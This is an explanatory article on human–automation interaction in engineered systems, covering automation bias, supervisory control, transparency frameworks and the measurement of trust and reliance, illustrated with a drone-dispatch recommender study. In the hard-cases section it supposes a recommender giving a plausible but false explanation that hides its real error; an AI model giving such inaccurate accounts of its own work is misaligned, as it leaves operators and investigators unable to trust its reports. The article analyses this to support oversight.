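# Making human–AI interaction visible in engineered systems: trust, failure analysis and redesign

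## People and automation in one working system

An engineered system is a set of parts that people design to do a job together, such as an airliner, a chemical plant or the patient monitors on a hospital ward. In most such systems, people do some of the work and automation does the rest. Automation is any machinery or software that carries out a task a person would otherwise do. Some automation follows rules that an engineer wrote, as a conventional autopilot does. Some is artificial intelligence (AI), software whose behaviour comes largely from training on data, and nobody can look up exactly what it will do in a manual.

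Sarter and Woods (1993) treat people, automation, displays, alarms, written procedures and even paper notes as one system, because each affects how the others work. Their report for NASA, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, examines airline pilots and their flight computers. Many failures of such systems begin in the interaction between people and automation, when a person acts on a wrong idea of what the automation is doing, or the automation carries out an instruction the person did not mean to give.

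### An operator and a recommender

In a laboratory task reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 undergraduates directed uninhabited vehicles, meaning drones and their counterparts on land and water. For each mission, the screen shows a map with a search area and two vehicles, and the operator has to send the better one. The choice depends on how long each vehicle takes to arrive, how easily others can discover it and how much fuel it uses, with lower figures better on all three. Each mission gives the figures different percentage weights, and conditions on a vehicle's route, such as rain, can raise or lower the figures. The map always shows four such conditions, of which one to three matter.

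A software aid called the Recommender uses the same information to choose a vehicle, which it presents as Plan A, with the other vehicle as Plan B. The operator has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, and then learns whether each of them was right. The Recommender picks the better vehicle on 75% of missions. On the rest, it misses a condition on the route, miscalculates the effect of one, or does both. The experimenters chose these errors in advance, so the Recommender stands in for a real decision aid and is not a trained AI model.

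Suppose arrival time carries 80% of the weight in choosing a vehicle for a mission. Vehicle 1 needs 10 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 12, and the two are otherwise similar. But rain will add 4 minutes to vehicle 1's trip, so vehicle 2 is the right choice. A Recommender that doesn't account for the rain will propose vehicle 1, and that proposal can look just like a good one on the screen.

In practice missions without the Recommender, the students chose correctly a little over 80% of the time. An operator who accepted every recommendation would therefore do worse than the average student working alone. The Recommender is useful only if the operator can tell in each mission whether to accept its recommendation.

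Experimenters often have people respond to an automated proposal. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* includes six such studies, 35% of those it covers. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a 2025 experiment with 73 students, uses 150 missions of the vehicle task and adds information about the risk of each decision.

### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

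The operator can misuse the automation by accepting Plan A when Plan B is better, or disuse it by choosing Plan B when Plan A is better. Over 100 missions, an operator who always accepts Plan A commits 25 misuses and no disuses, while one who always rejects it commits 75 disuses and no misuses. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives real examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

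Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 paper Lee and See follow, define misuse and disuse more loosely, as overreliance on automation and neglect of it. They say that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers forget how rare the condition is that the alarm is meant to detect. If an alarm detects 99% of faults and goes off wrongly on only 1% of fault-free checks, and one check in 1,000 involves a real fault, then 100,000 checks will produce 99 true alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of alarms will indicate a real fault. An operator who learns to ignore this alarm is responding sensibly to experience, but will sooner or later ignore a real fault. Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

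Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other information, even when the other information is correct. For example, an operator may see the rain on the map but accept Plan A anyway because the Recommender chose it. The bias can also lead to omissions, as when a person who depends on an alarm overlooks a fault that did not set it off. A count of misuses, which are individual acts, does not measure this tendency on its own, because some operators will check bad advice properly but accept it after getting the sum wrong in the 25 seconds they have.

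### Supervisory control and its ironies

In supervisory control, a person works through automation instead of operating the physical equipment directly. Wickens, Hollands and colleagues (2015), in *Engineering Psychology and Human Performance*, credit Sheridan and Verplanck (1978) with the term. A pilot, for example, may enter a target altitude and let the flight computer take the aircraft there. The supervisor's job includes planning, instructing the automation, monitoring it, diagnosing trouble and stepping in. Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983), in *Supervisory Control Systems*, found such jobs in nuclear plants, ships, urban rail, deep-sea robotics and patient monitoring, and noted that the operator's decisions can have very serious consequences.

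In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how automation affects the person left supervising it. She starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

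People are badly suited to monitoring automation. Bainbridge cites laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

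Taking over manual control is harder still. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who has spent months watching may make the process oscillate around its target and be unable to tell whether the plant or their own clumsiness is to blame. The operator also knows little about the current state of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a supervisor who must act fast has only minimal information. Operators also have to take over when something has probably gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

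*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based on other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and not all of its points apply to every job. The vehicle operator makes a decision every 25 seconds or less, so the half-hour limit on attention hardly applies. The problem of checking does apply, because the Recommender combines several figures before the operator sees Plan A. The commentary *AI and the ironies of automation* extends Bainbridge's argument to office work in which a person monitors AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own.

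Bainbridge observes that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it. A controller might, for example, keep the level in a tank steady by opening the inlet valve wider as a leak grows. The level gauge then shows nothing unusual until the valve is fully open and the controller can no longer make up for the leak. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously, and she endorses the view that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

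### Situation awareness, modes and surprises

This supervisor lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. They divide it into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and anticipating what will come next. For the leaking tank, the first is seeing how far the valve has opened, the second is realising that a wide-open valve and a steady tank level point to a leak, and the third is predicting when the valve will reach its limit.

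Once automation shares the work, its behaviour is part of the situation people need to understand. Sarter and Woods cite the aviation researcher Earl Wiener for the three questions pilots most often ask on a highly automated flight deck: what is it doing, why is it doing that, and what will it do next? These match the three levels of situation awareness almost exactly. Sarter and Woods add a fourth question, about how the crew got into the current mode.

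A mode is a setting that determines how a device behaves and how it interprets the next input. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is performed while the device is in another. In one airliner, pilots entered either a rate of descent or an angle of descent on the same display, where 2,500 feet a minute looked almost the same as 2.5 degrees. A pilot who overlooked the mode could therefore command a very different descent from the one intended. Simple devices such as word processors change mode only when the user does something. Flight computers can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude, or to keep it out of an unsafe state, so pilots have to keep track of changes they did not request.

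When crews lose track of what the automation is doing, they may experience an automation surprise, in which the automation does something they did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. A typical case is an aircraft that flies past the point where its crew expected it to begin descending. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, find the risk greatest when the automation acts without an instruction immediately before, the crew has gaps in its understanding of how the automation works, and the displays give weak feedback about what the automation is doing and will do. They also find that crews mostly discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's movement and seldom from the displays, which may leave little time to recover.

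### A failure with no broken part

Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots fly a mission in a simulator, and saw the same small failure several times. A pilot would enter a new target for the flight path and wait for the aircraft to respond. The computer stored the target but carried on as before, because its design requires the pilot to activate a mode as a separate step.

Every component here worked as specified. The target was the one the pilot wanted, the computer handled it as designed, and the aircraft followed the computer's commands. The pilot believed the computer was acting on the new target, but it had no information that the pilot was waiting. Sarter and Woods explain the mistake by comparing the computer with a human colleague, who would take the mention of a new target as a request to go there.

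During an aborted takeoff in the same simulation, where more was at stake, 65% of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was in control, so they did not disconnect it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four was following standard procedure without understanding what the automation was doing. The researchers designed the scenario to expose such gaps, so the figures do not measure how often these errors happen on ordinary flights. Woods and Sarter describe coordination breakdowns in regular operations as occasional and mostly harmless, though an unnoticed change of mode contributed to the Bangalore air crash of 1990.

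### Who needs to see the interaction

The operator needs to see it during the work, soon enough to act. In the vehicle task, that means finding out within 25 seconds that the Recommender has left out the rain.

An investigator examines the system after a failure, already knowing the outcome. Woods and Sarter warn that reviewers with this knowledge tend to remark that all the necessary data was available and wonder why nobody put it together. If a vehicle arrives late, the investigator needs to know, in sequence, what the Recommender took into account, what the screen showed and what the operator did at the time. Without that information, human error is the easy finding. Accident analysts cite breakdowns in human performance as a contributor to about 70 or 75% of aviation mishaps, but Woods and Sarter object to treating that figure as a reason to remove the human.

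Between versions, the designer has to decide what to change. When Woods and Sarter confronted designers with evidence of such breakdowns, some answered that the system had "performed as designed", which was often true but did not solve the problem. A designer may also see too few failures to learn from, because skilled crews work around clumsy features. For example, a Recommender's designer who reads only accident reports will not learn that operators have been correcting for the rain.

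The claim examined here is that operators can trust the system as far as it deserves, investigators can explain its failures and designers can improve the next version when they can all see who did what, on what information and with what authority. Without this visibility, good components and capable people are not enough to achieve any of these aims.

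## What transparency of an interaction means

Interaction transparency is how well the people concerned can see who did what, on what information and with what authority, when people and automated components work together. The term needs defining because writers on technology use "transparent" in two almost opposite senses, neither of which covers the whole interaction.

### Seeing through and seeing into

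Seeing-through transparency means that the automation does not obstruct the operator's perception of the task. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* gives the example of a person working a robot by remote control. If the robot responds without delay and the feedback is good, the operator can handle distant objects as if there were no machine in between. In *Varieties of Transparency*, Andrada, Clowes and Smart find the same idea in philosophers' accounts of tools such as hammers, and point out that it depends on skill, since typists need practice before they can think about the sentence instead of the keys.

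Seeing-into transparency means showing the automation's own state, reasoning or predictions. The review uses this meaning but suggests "apparent" would be a better word, since the aim is to make the automation noticeable.

A device can have either kind of transparency without the other. Facebook's EdgeRank algorithm selected the posts that people saw. People could keep up with friends without thinking about the software, but they could see very little of how it chose the posts.

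The two kinds of transparency can also conflict on a single display, as Andrada and colleagues show with Google Maps. A driver in traffic needs to glance at the screen, take in the next turn and look back at the road. Obtrusive notices about road conditions and route changes would reveal more of what the software is doing, but would probably be dangerous. Yet the driver may have good reason to ask why the software chose this route, and a screen that shows only the next turn does not include that information. Andrada and colleagues suggest that the software offer its reasons and settings while the driver plans the trip, and keep the screen simple on the road. This is sensible, though it helps less when the route changes during the drive and the driver wants to know why.

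Graphic design can ease the conflict too. Ecological interface design turns abstract properties of a system into shapes, sizes and colours that people can take in at a glance. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes map icons whose size and opacity represent how soon a vehicle can reach a target and what it can do. An operator reads these icons as part of the map, even though they convey something about the automation.

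### What the definition covers

Human-factors researchers mostly define transparency in terms of the automation, but they disagree about what it consists of. Chen and colleagues define it as a quality of the interface: how well it lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, defines it as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. Rajabiyazdi, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, describes it as disclosing the automation's hidden complexity, and one of her slides reads "Transparency is a mess". If a screen displays a fact that the operator never takes in, there may be transparency under the definition from Chen and colleagues but not under Bhaskara's.

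Interaction transparency covers what the people did as well as what the automation did. It also serves a wider audience, including investigators who arrive weeks later. "Who did what" covers proposals, actions and failures to act. "On what information" means the information each party used, which may be much less than the system held. "With what authority" means who was entitled to decide, who could overrule them and what would happen if nobody decided.

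Authority is the easiest of these to overlook. In the vehicle task, the Recommender proposes and the operator decides. If 25 seconds pass without a decision, the software records an incorrect response and moves on. Another design could use an identical screen but dispatch the Plan A vehicle when the time runs out, in which case an operator who hesitated would be giving consent instead of withholding it.

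### Lyons's scheme

In *Being Transparent about Transparency*, Lyons (2013) argued that researchers had limited transparency to explanations of odd behaviour, reliability figures and accounts of how a system analyses data. He proposed a longer list of what people need to know when they work with a robot, divided into six "models".

Four of these concern the robot and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and its general rules for dealing with people, including whether and when it may override a human instruction.
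- The task model covers the robot's current goal, progress, capabilities and errors. Lyons imagines a search-and-rescue robot hovering over one spot. A person who knows that it is checking a victim for signs of life will leave it alone, but one who thinks it should be returning to base will suspect a fault.
- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions. Suppose it locates emergency zones by combining satellite images with ground sensors. Someone who knows this, and learns that the sensors are compromised, can take more manual control.
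- The environment model covers the terrain, weather, threats and time limits that the robot has registered. A robot that climbs to avoid hostile fire may have weaker sensors at the new height, and its human teammates should then rely on it less.

The remaining two models concern the people. The teamwork model covers which tasks belong to the robot and which to the person, and how much autonomy the robot currently has. The human state model covers what the robot has detected about the person's workload, emotions and physical condition. Lyons points to car systems that detect a tired driver and, if necessary, take control.

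Lyons calls this second group "robot-of-human" transparency. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) points out that the robot is the sender throughout his scheme, although the term is easy to misread as information that people send to the robot. A car that measures a driver's drowsiness but displays nothing has a model of the driver but isn't transparent about it. To be transparent, it would also have to show the driver that it has classed them as drowsy and is about to act on that.

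Some of this can be taught instead of displayed. Lyons expects training to establish the robot's purpose and methods in advance, while a display can show the division of labour if it is updated as that division changes. He proposed his scheme without testing it in an experiment, and researchers have seldom built displays from it. Of the 17 experiments in the 2022 review, only one used his scheme, while eight used the model that Chen and colleagues published a year after his.

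### The SAT model and the vehicle recommender

Chen and colleagues' Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information a display gives about an automated agent into three levels, which correspond to perceiving, understanding and anticipating. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is its projection of what will happen, with the likelihood of success and any uncertainty.

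Tatasciore and colleagues used the model to design two displays for the Recommender. The low-transparency display roughly corresponds to level 1. It names Plan A and has a table with a row for each of the three measures, with taller rows for measures that are weighted more heavily. In the mission with the rain, the operator would see a tall row for arrival time and a recommendation to send vehicle 1. The map would show the rain, but nothing would indicate whether the Recommender had allowed for it.

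The high-transparency display adds levels 2 and 3. The table marks which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each measure, and three bar graphs show the scores it calculated. Symbols above each bar show which conditions the Recommender counted and how much it added or subtracted for each. In the rain mission, vehicle 1's bar for arrival time would show 10 minutes with no rain symbol above it, although the map shows rain that adds 4 minutes. If the Recommender had counted the rain but miscalculated its effect, the rain symbol would appear with the wrong figure, such as 1 minute. The operator can catch either error by comparing the graph with the map.

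An operator who spots an error still has to redo the sum, because the error may not change which vehicle is better. The experimenters included an error of this kind on a tenth of the missions with correct advice. For example, if the rain added only 1 minute, a Recommender that ignored it would still be right to choose vehicle 1, because 11 minutes is less than 12.

Chen and colleagues started from a theory of situation awareness in which each level builds on the one below. The SAT levels, however, are separate kinds of information, so a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome. This would be risky in the rain mission, because an operator who saw only the proposal and projection, "vehicle 1, 10 minutes", would have no sign that the projection omitted the rain.

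It is also hard to tell which level a piece of information belongs to. The Recommender's bars show both its reasoning and its predictions. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) built three displays for a robotic ground vehicle, and for level 2 they marked areas of the map that would help or hinder it. A later display for the same project instead used an icon for the main motive behind the vehicle's current action. Two level 2 displays can therefore have almost nothing in common, which makes the effects of SAT-based displays harder to compare.

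*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) proposes extending the model so that transparency runs in both directions. The ground vehicle in the paper is a robotic mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The display includes what the robot has registered about the squad's actions, so a soldier can notice when it has misread them. The paper calls this an initial step and describes planned controls that would let the soldier change the robot's priorities.

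A return channel is useful because people often have information the software lacks. Suppose a planning agent weighs three constraints, and its operator has an intelligence report showing that one of them no longer matters. If the display lists the constraints, the operator can tell the agent to drop that one. With the Recommender, an operator who notices that rain is missing can choose Plan B but cannot enter a correction, and the choice alone does not show that rain was the reason. Designers call the ability to redirect automation directability, and treat it as a requirement alongside observability and predictability.

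### Separate grades for separate audiences

Lyons, like Chen and colleagues, focuses mainly on the person working with the system. Other people may need different information, even to answer the same question. Andrada and colleagues give the example of users and regulators who are both judging whether a system is trustworthy.

IEEE 7001, a transparency standard for autonomous systems, builds this difference into its measurements. The draft that Winfield and colleagues described in 2021 defines separate levels, from 0 for no transparency up to 5, for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses, with no overall grade. For users, the lower levels call for documentation and training material, and the higher ones for explanations of what the system has just done or would do in a hypothetical situation. The levels for the public cover matters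 such as whether people know they are encountering an autonomous system. Those for certifiers cover evidence of how the system was designed and tested, and those for investigators cover what it records. A Recommender with excellent bar graphs but no stored record might therefore score well for users and very badly for investigators.

### Neighbouring ideas

Writers often use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably, but it is useful to call a model interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from input to output, and a system explainable if it can give reasons for a particular output. Rajabiyazdi applied both ideas in an experiment on hydraulic maintenance. She adjusted the size of a machine-learning model to make it easier to understand, then displayed either the weight of each factor in a prediction or the decision rules behind it. Interpretability and explainability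 help an engineer understand why the software predicts that a pump is failing, but they don't show who decided to keep the pump running or whether that person had seen the prediction.

**Published documentation.** *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023) classifies source code, public registers of algorithms and model cards (short descriptions of an AI model) as disclosures, and lists explanations separately. Other documentation covers training data. For example, *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) describes work on documenting what datasets are for, what they contain and how far people may use them. Such documents describe a system in general, so they can state that the Recommender sometimes misses rain, but cannot show that it missed the rain on this mission.

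A result is **traceable** if someone can follow it back through the steps and data that produced it. The European Commission's expert group on AI, quoted by Andrada and colleagues, presents traceability mechanisms as one way to achieve transparency. These mechanisms are most useful after the event, and they cover only what was recorded. Even a perfect trace of the Recommender's calculation would omit what the operator looked at.

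Researchers disagree about whether confidence displays count as transparency. Chen and colleagues put the likelihood of success in level 3, and *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* describes a classification in which confidence estimates make up the highest level. *Transparent systems, opaque results* lists confidence displays among several forms of transparency, including raw data and instruction about the algorithm. Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish confidence ratings from transparency because a rating gives a probability that the advice is right but doesn't show how the automation produced it.

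Their own design supports keeping them apart. For some students, the Recommender labelled each recommendation "highly confident" (90%) or "somewhat confident" (60%). Over 100 missions, each label appeared 50 times. Of the "highly confident" recommendations, 45 were right, compared with 30 of the "somewhat confident" ones. An operator who rejected everything marked "somewhat confident" would avoid 20 bad choices but also lose 30 good ones. The label is a good reason to look more closely, but the operator can tell which 20 to reject only by checking the map and the graph.

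### Four hard cases

Suppose the Recommender writes every figure, condition and calculation to a log of several hundred lines per mission. The log is complete and accurate, but an operator with 25 seconds cannot use it. Andrada and colleagues distinguish between what is transparent in principle and what is transparent in practice, to a particular person with particular skills. The definition used here is based on what people *can see*, so the log provides almost no transparency to the operator but a great deal to an investigator who has a week to read it. Some records help nobody, such as the numerical weights inside a neural network when people can inspect them but cannot work out what they mean.

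Even a correct account of an algorithm does not make an interaction transparent if the people in it cannot tell who has authority at that moment. In Sarter and Woods's simulated aborted takeoff, most of the pilots did not realise that the autothrottle was engaged. A full description of how it calculates thrust would not have helped them. In Lyons's terms, they could have had a perfect analytical model and still lacked the teamwork model.

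In the third, harder case, the graph clearly lacks a rain symbol, but the tired operator accepts Plan A after two seconds without looking. The display gave the operator the opportunity to see the error, and more information about the Recommender would not have helped. *Seeing without knowing* criticises the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and the same caution applies to a display that nobody reads. If the record contains only "Plan A accepted", the operator's part in the interaction is still invisible to everyone else, and an investigator cannot distinguish a hasty acceptance from a careful check that went wrong. Recording the response time would help a little. Lyons's human state model would go further by having the system detect fatigue and respond to it, but the operator would then work under observation, and a system that tracks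 eyes or heart rate can still misclassify a stare as attention.

Finally, the Recommender could produce a sentence of explanation with each proposal. On the rain mission, it might read, "Vehicle 1 arrives sooner, even allowing for rain." The sentence is clear, relevant and quick to read, but the calculation did not include rain. An operator who believes it has less reason to check the map than one who received no explanation. A false account adds nothing to interaction transparency because it describes something that did not happen, and it can reduce transparency by hiding the real error. The bar graphs in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment avoided this problem because they displayed the Recommender's mistakes along with its correct steps. Any explanation, including an AI agent's report on its own work, similarly needs to reflect what the system did.

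### What must be visible, to whom and when

These cases rule out a single display or document that makes an interaction transparent to everybody. For the vehicle task, the requirements would look something like this:

| Who | When | What they must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Within the 25 seconds | The proposal, the conditions the Recommender counted, and what will happen if the operator does nothing |
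| Certifier | Before the system enters service | How the Recommender and its operators perform together, and the kinds of error each makes |
| Bystander | On meeting a vehicle | That the vehicle is uninhabited, and who is responsible for it |
| Investigator | After a failure | What the Recommender calculated, what the screen showed, what the operator did and when, and who had authority |
| Designer | Between versions | Patterns over many missions, including those where the operator put the Recommender right |

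The operator's list has to be short because every extra item takes time to read. The investigator's list can be long, but someone has to decide what goes on it before the system goes into service. If the software did not record what was on the screen when the operator accepted Plan A, an investigator may be unable to recover it.

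## Trust, reliance and what calibration requires

An operator who accepts Plan A without looking at the graph may trust the Recommender too much, or may just be tired. A better display might help if the problem is too much trust, and a shorter shift might help if it is fatigue. To tell the two apart, researchers have to separate what people think of a system from what they do with it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

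Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. A system's trustworthiness is how well it performs the task at hand under the current conditions. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting Plan A.

Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator might believe that the Recommender often misses rain, feel wary of it and intend to check the map, but run out of time and accept Plan A. This operator relies on the Recommender without trusting it. Someone else may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand.

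In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no agreed definition of appropriate trust and described confusion between it and appropriate reliance.

According to Lee and See, people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and has done, such as being right on 75% of missions. Process is how it works, such as adding the effect of weather to a vehicle's travel time. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The Recommender's purpose is to choose between two vehicles, so its record on that task is no reason to trust it to decide where to search.

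People also infer one kind of information from another. After a run of good recommendations, an operator may assume that the calculation behind them is sound, when they may have been good only because it had not rained. Lee and See report that trust resting on a single basis tends to be fragile, and that trust in automation need not start with performance. New operators have often read what a system is for before seeing any results, so they may begin with something close to faith. The high-transparency display in the vehicle task mostly adds process information. Operators learn how well the Recommender performs from the feedback after each mission.

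Lee and See then describe several ways in which trust can match or fail to match a system's capability:

- Calibration is the overall match between the two. Overtrust exceeds what the system can do and distrust falls short of it.
- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If the Recommender is much worse in rain and the operator's trust barely drops, resolution is poor.
- Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions or modes. An operator might trust the Recommender's fuel figures but not its arrival times.
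- Temporal specificity means that trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment, instead of reflecting only the long-term record.

### The trust gap

Calibration can be written as a signed gap:

gap = trust − trustworthiness

Subtracting the system's capability from the operator's trust gives a positive gap for overtrust and a negative one for distrust. Both must be on the same scale, so we can treat trust as the operator's stated probability that each recommendation is right. This is a simplification, because Lee and See think trust is partly a feeling. *The more you know* (2019), a study of automated driving, adopts Muir's 1987 ideal, in which calibrated trust corresponds exactly to what the system can do and the gap is zero.

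An average gap of zero between an operator's expectations and the Recommender's accuracy is weak evidence of good calibration. The Recommender's confidence labels split the missions into two equal groups, in which it was right 90% and 60% of the time. An operator who gives every recommendation a 75% chance of being right has gaps of −15 and +15 points, which average zero. An operator who reads the labels backwards, expecting 60% where the truth is 90% and 90% where it is 60%, has gaps of −30 and +30, which also average zero. Averaging the sizes of the gaps without their signs gives 15 points for the first operator and 30 for the second, which at least shows that both are miscalibrated.

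Even an operator who judges the reliability of both groups exactly right may make bad decisions. If Plan A has a 60% chance of being right, Plan B has only 40%, so without further checking it makes sense to accept Plan A every time, which results in all 25 misuses. *The more you know* associates calibrated trust with the absence of both misuse and disuse, but that follows only if trust differs between good and bad recommendations within each group.

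A single recommendation is either right or wrong, so its trustworthiness has to be a success rate over similar missions, and someone has to choose which missions count as similar. Grouping missions by label, by weather or by the number of conditions on the route can give the same operator three different trust gaps. This matters in practice because some software, such as CRiDiT, computes a trust gap while it runs.

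### Three operators

Suppose three operators each receive 100 recommendations, of which 75 are correct. Operator A accepts them all. Operator B accepts 80% of the correct ones and rejects 60% of the incorrect ones. Operator C ignores their content and accepts a random 75%, so C's figures below are averages over many repetitions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good recommendations accepted, of 75 | 75 | 60 | 56.25 |
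| Bad recommendations rejected, of 25 | 0 | 15 | 6.25 |
| Right decisions, of 100 | 75 | 75 | 62.5 |
| Acceptance rate | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| Hit rate | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Correct-rejection rate | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 0.41 (corrected) | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| Bias c | −2.27 (corrected) | −0.29 | −0.67 |

A and B have the same score, but A's errors are all misuses, while B's are 10 misuses and 15 disuses. If accepting a bad plan does more harm than rejecting a good one, B is the better operator. C accepts exactly as often as the Recommender is right, so C would look well calibrated under an early definition that Mehrotra and colleagues describe, which compared people's reliance with the system's reliability. But C is right only about 62 times, because C is as likely to accept a bad plan as a good one.

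The last four rows come from signal detection theory, which separately measures how well a person can tell two things apart and how readily they say yes in general. The hit rate (H) is the share of good recommendations that the operator accepts. The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of bad recommendations that the operator accepts, and the correct-rejection rate is the share of bad ones that the operator rejects, or 1 − F.

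In the theory's standard model, each recommendation gives the operator an impression of how good it looks. Good recommendations look better on average, but the impressions vary, so the two bell curves overlap. The operator accepts whatever looks better than some threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), an experiment on different designs for AI assistance, uses the usual formulas:

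d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0. For B, Z(0.80) is about 0.84 and Z(0.40) is about −0.25, which makes d′ about 1.09 and c about −0.29. A negative c means a tendency to accept. C's two rates are equal, so its d′ is zero.

A's hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 1, and Z(1) is infinite, so d′ can't be calculated directly. A common remedy, which *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses for rates of 0 or 1, is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of cases. A's hit rate then becomes 75.5/76, or 0.993, and the false-alarm rate 25.5/26, or 0.981. The resulting d′ is 0.41 only because there were three times as many good recommendations as bad ones. With equal numbers, it would be zero. A did not distinguish good recommendations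 from bad ones, so a researcher who reported 0.41 without comment would wrongly imply that A did.

Separating d′ and c also shows how each operator could improve. B's threshold is too strict for a system that is right three times out of four. On the standard model, the best threshold for someone with B's sensitivity is a c of about −1.0, where B would accept 94% of the good recommendations and 68% of the bad, and be right about 79 times. To improve much further, B would have to get better at spotting errors. C would also do better by accepting more recommendations, but could be right at most 75 times that way, the same as A.

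Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) define the signal the other way round in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They treat oversight as the detection of inaccurate or unfair outputs, so a hit is an error caught. This changes the sign of c but leaves d′ the same. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses A′, a measure that does not assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. B's A′ is about 0.79.

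Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, divide an operator's losses differently. They compare the operator with an ideal decision-maker who must accept equally often but chooses the best recommendations to accept. Discrimination loss is how far the operator falls short of that ideal, and reliance loss is what the ideal decision-maker still loses by accepting too often or too seldom. If a perfect operator could catch every error, the right number to accept would be 75. C accepts 75, so C's whole loss of 37.5 missions is discrimination loss. B loses 5 missions by accepting only 70, and 20 by choosing badly among them. A loses 25, all from accepting too much. This example leaves out a restriction in their full method, which counts only cases where the person's own first answer differed from the AI's.

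People in real disagreements of this kind behave quite unlike operator A. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, colonoscopy and the detection of faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted its advice 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong. Those rates, which are averages over very different tasks, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63. People could hardly tell good advice from bad and mostly kept their own answer, even though the AI was right in about three disagreements out of five.

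### Questionnaires, behaviour and gaze

Hit rates measure reliance, so researchers usually study trust by asking people about it. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a 14-item scale that Schaefer developed in 2016. They report that people find some items ambiguous, define the words differently and have different ideas of what a robot is, so two people with the same score may not mean the same thing. Briefing people and defining terms beforehand partly helps.

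A trust rating taken at the end of a session is also skewed by whatever happened last. Suppose an operator's trust is 90 out of 100 for the first half of a session and falls to 50 for the second half after a run of errors. The final rating is 50, but the average over the session is 70. Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*, took repeated ratings and found that the average area under the resulting curve represented trust over the whole experience better than a single rating afterwards. But repeated questions interrupt the work, and an average doesn't show which recommendations the person trusted.

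A questionnaire about someone's general tendency to trust may also be a poor guide to how they behave. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures and those who scored low caught 18.7%.

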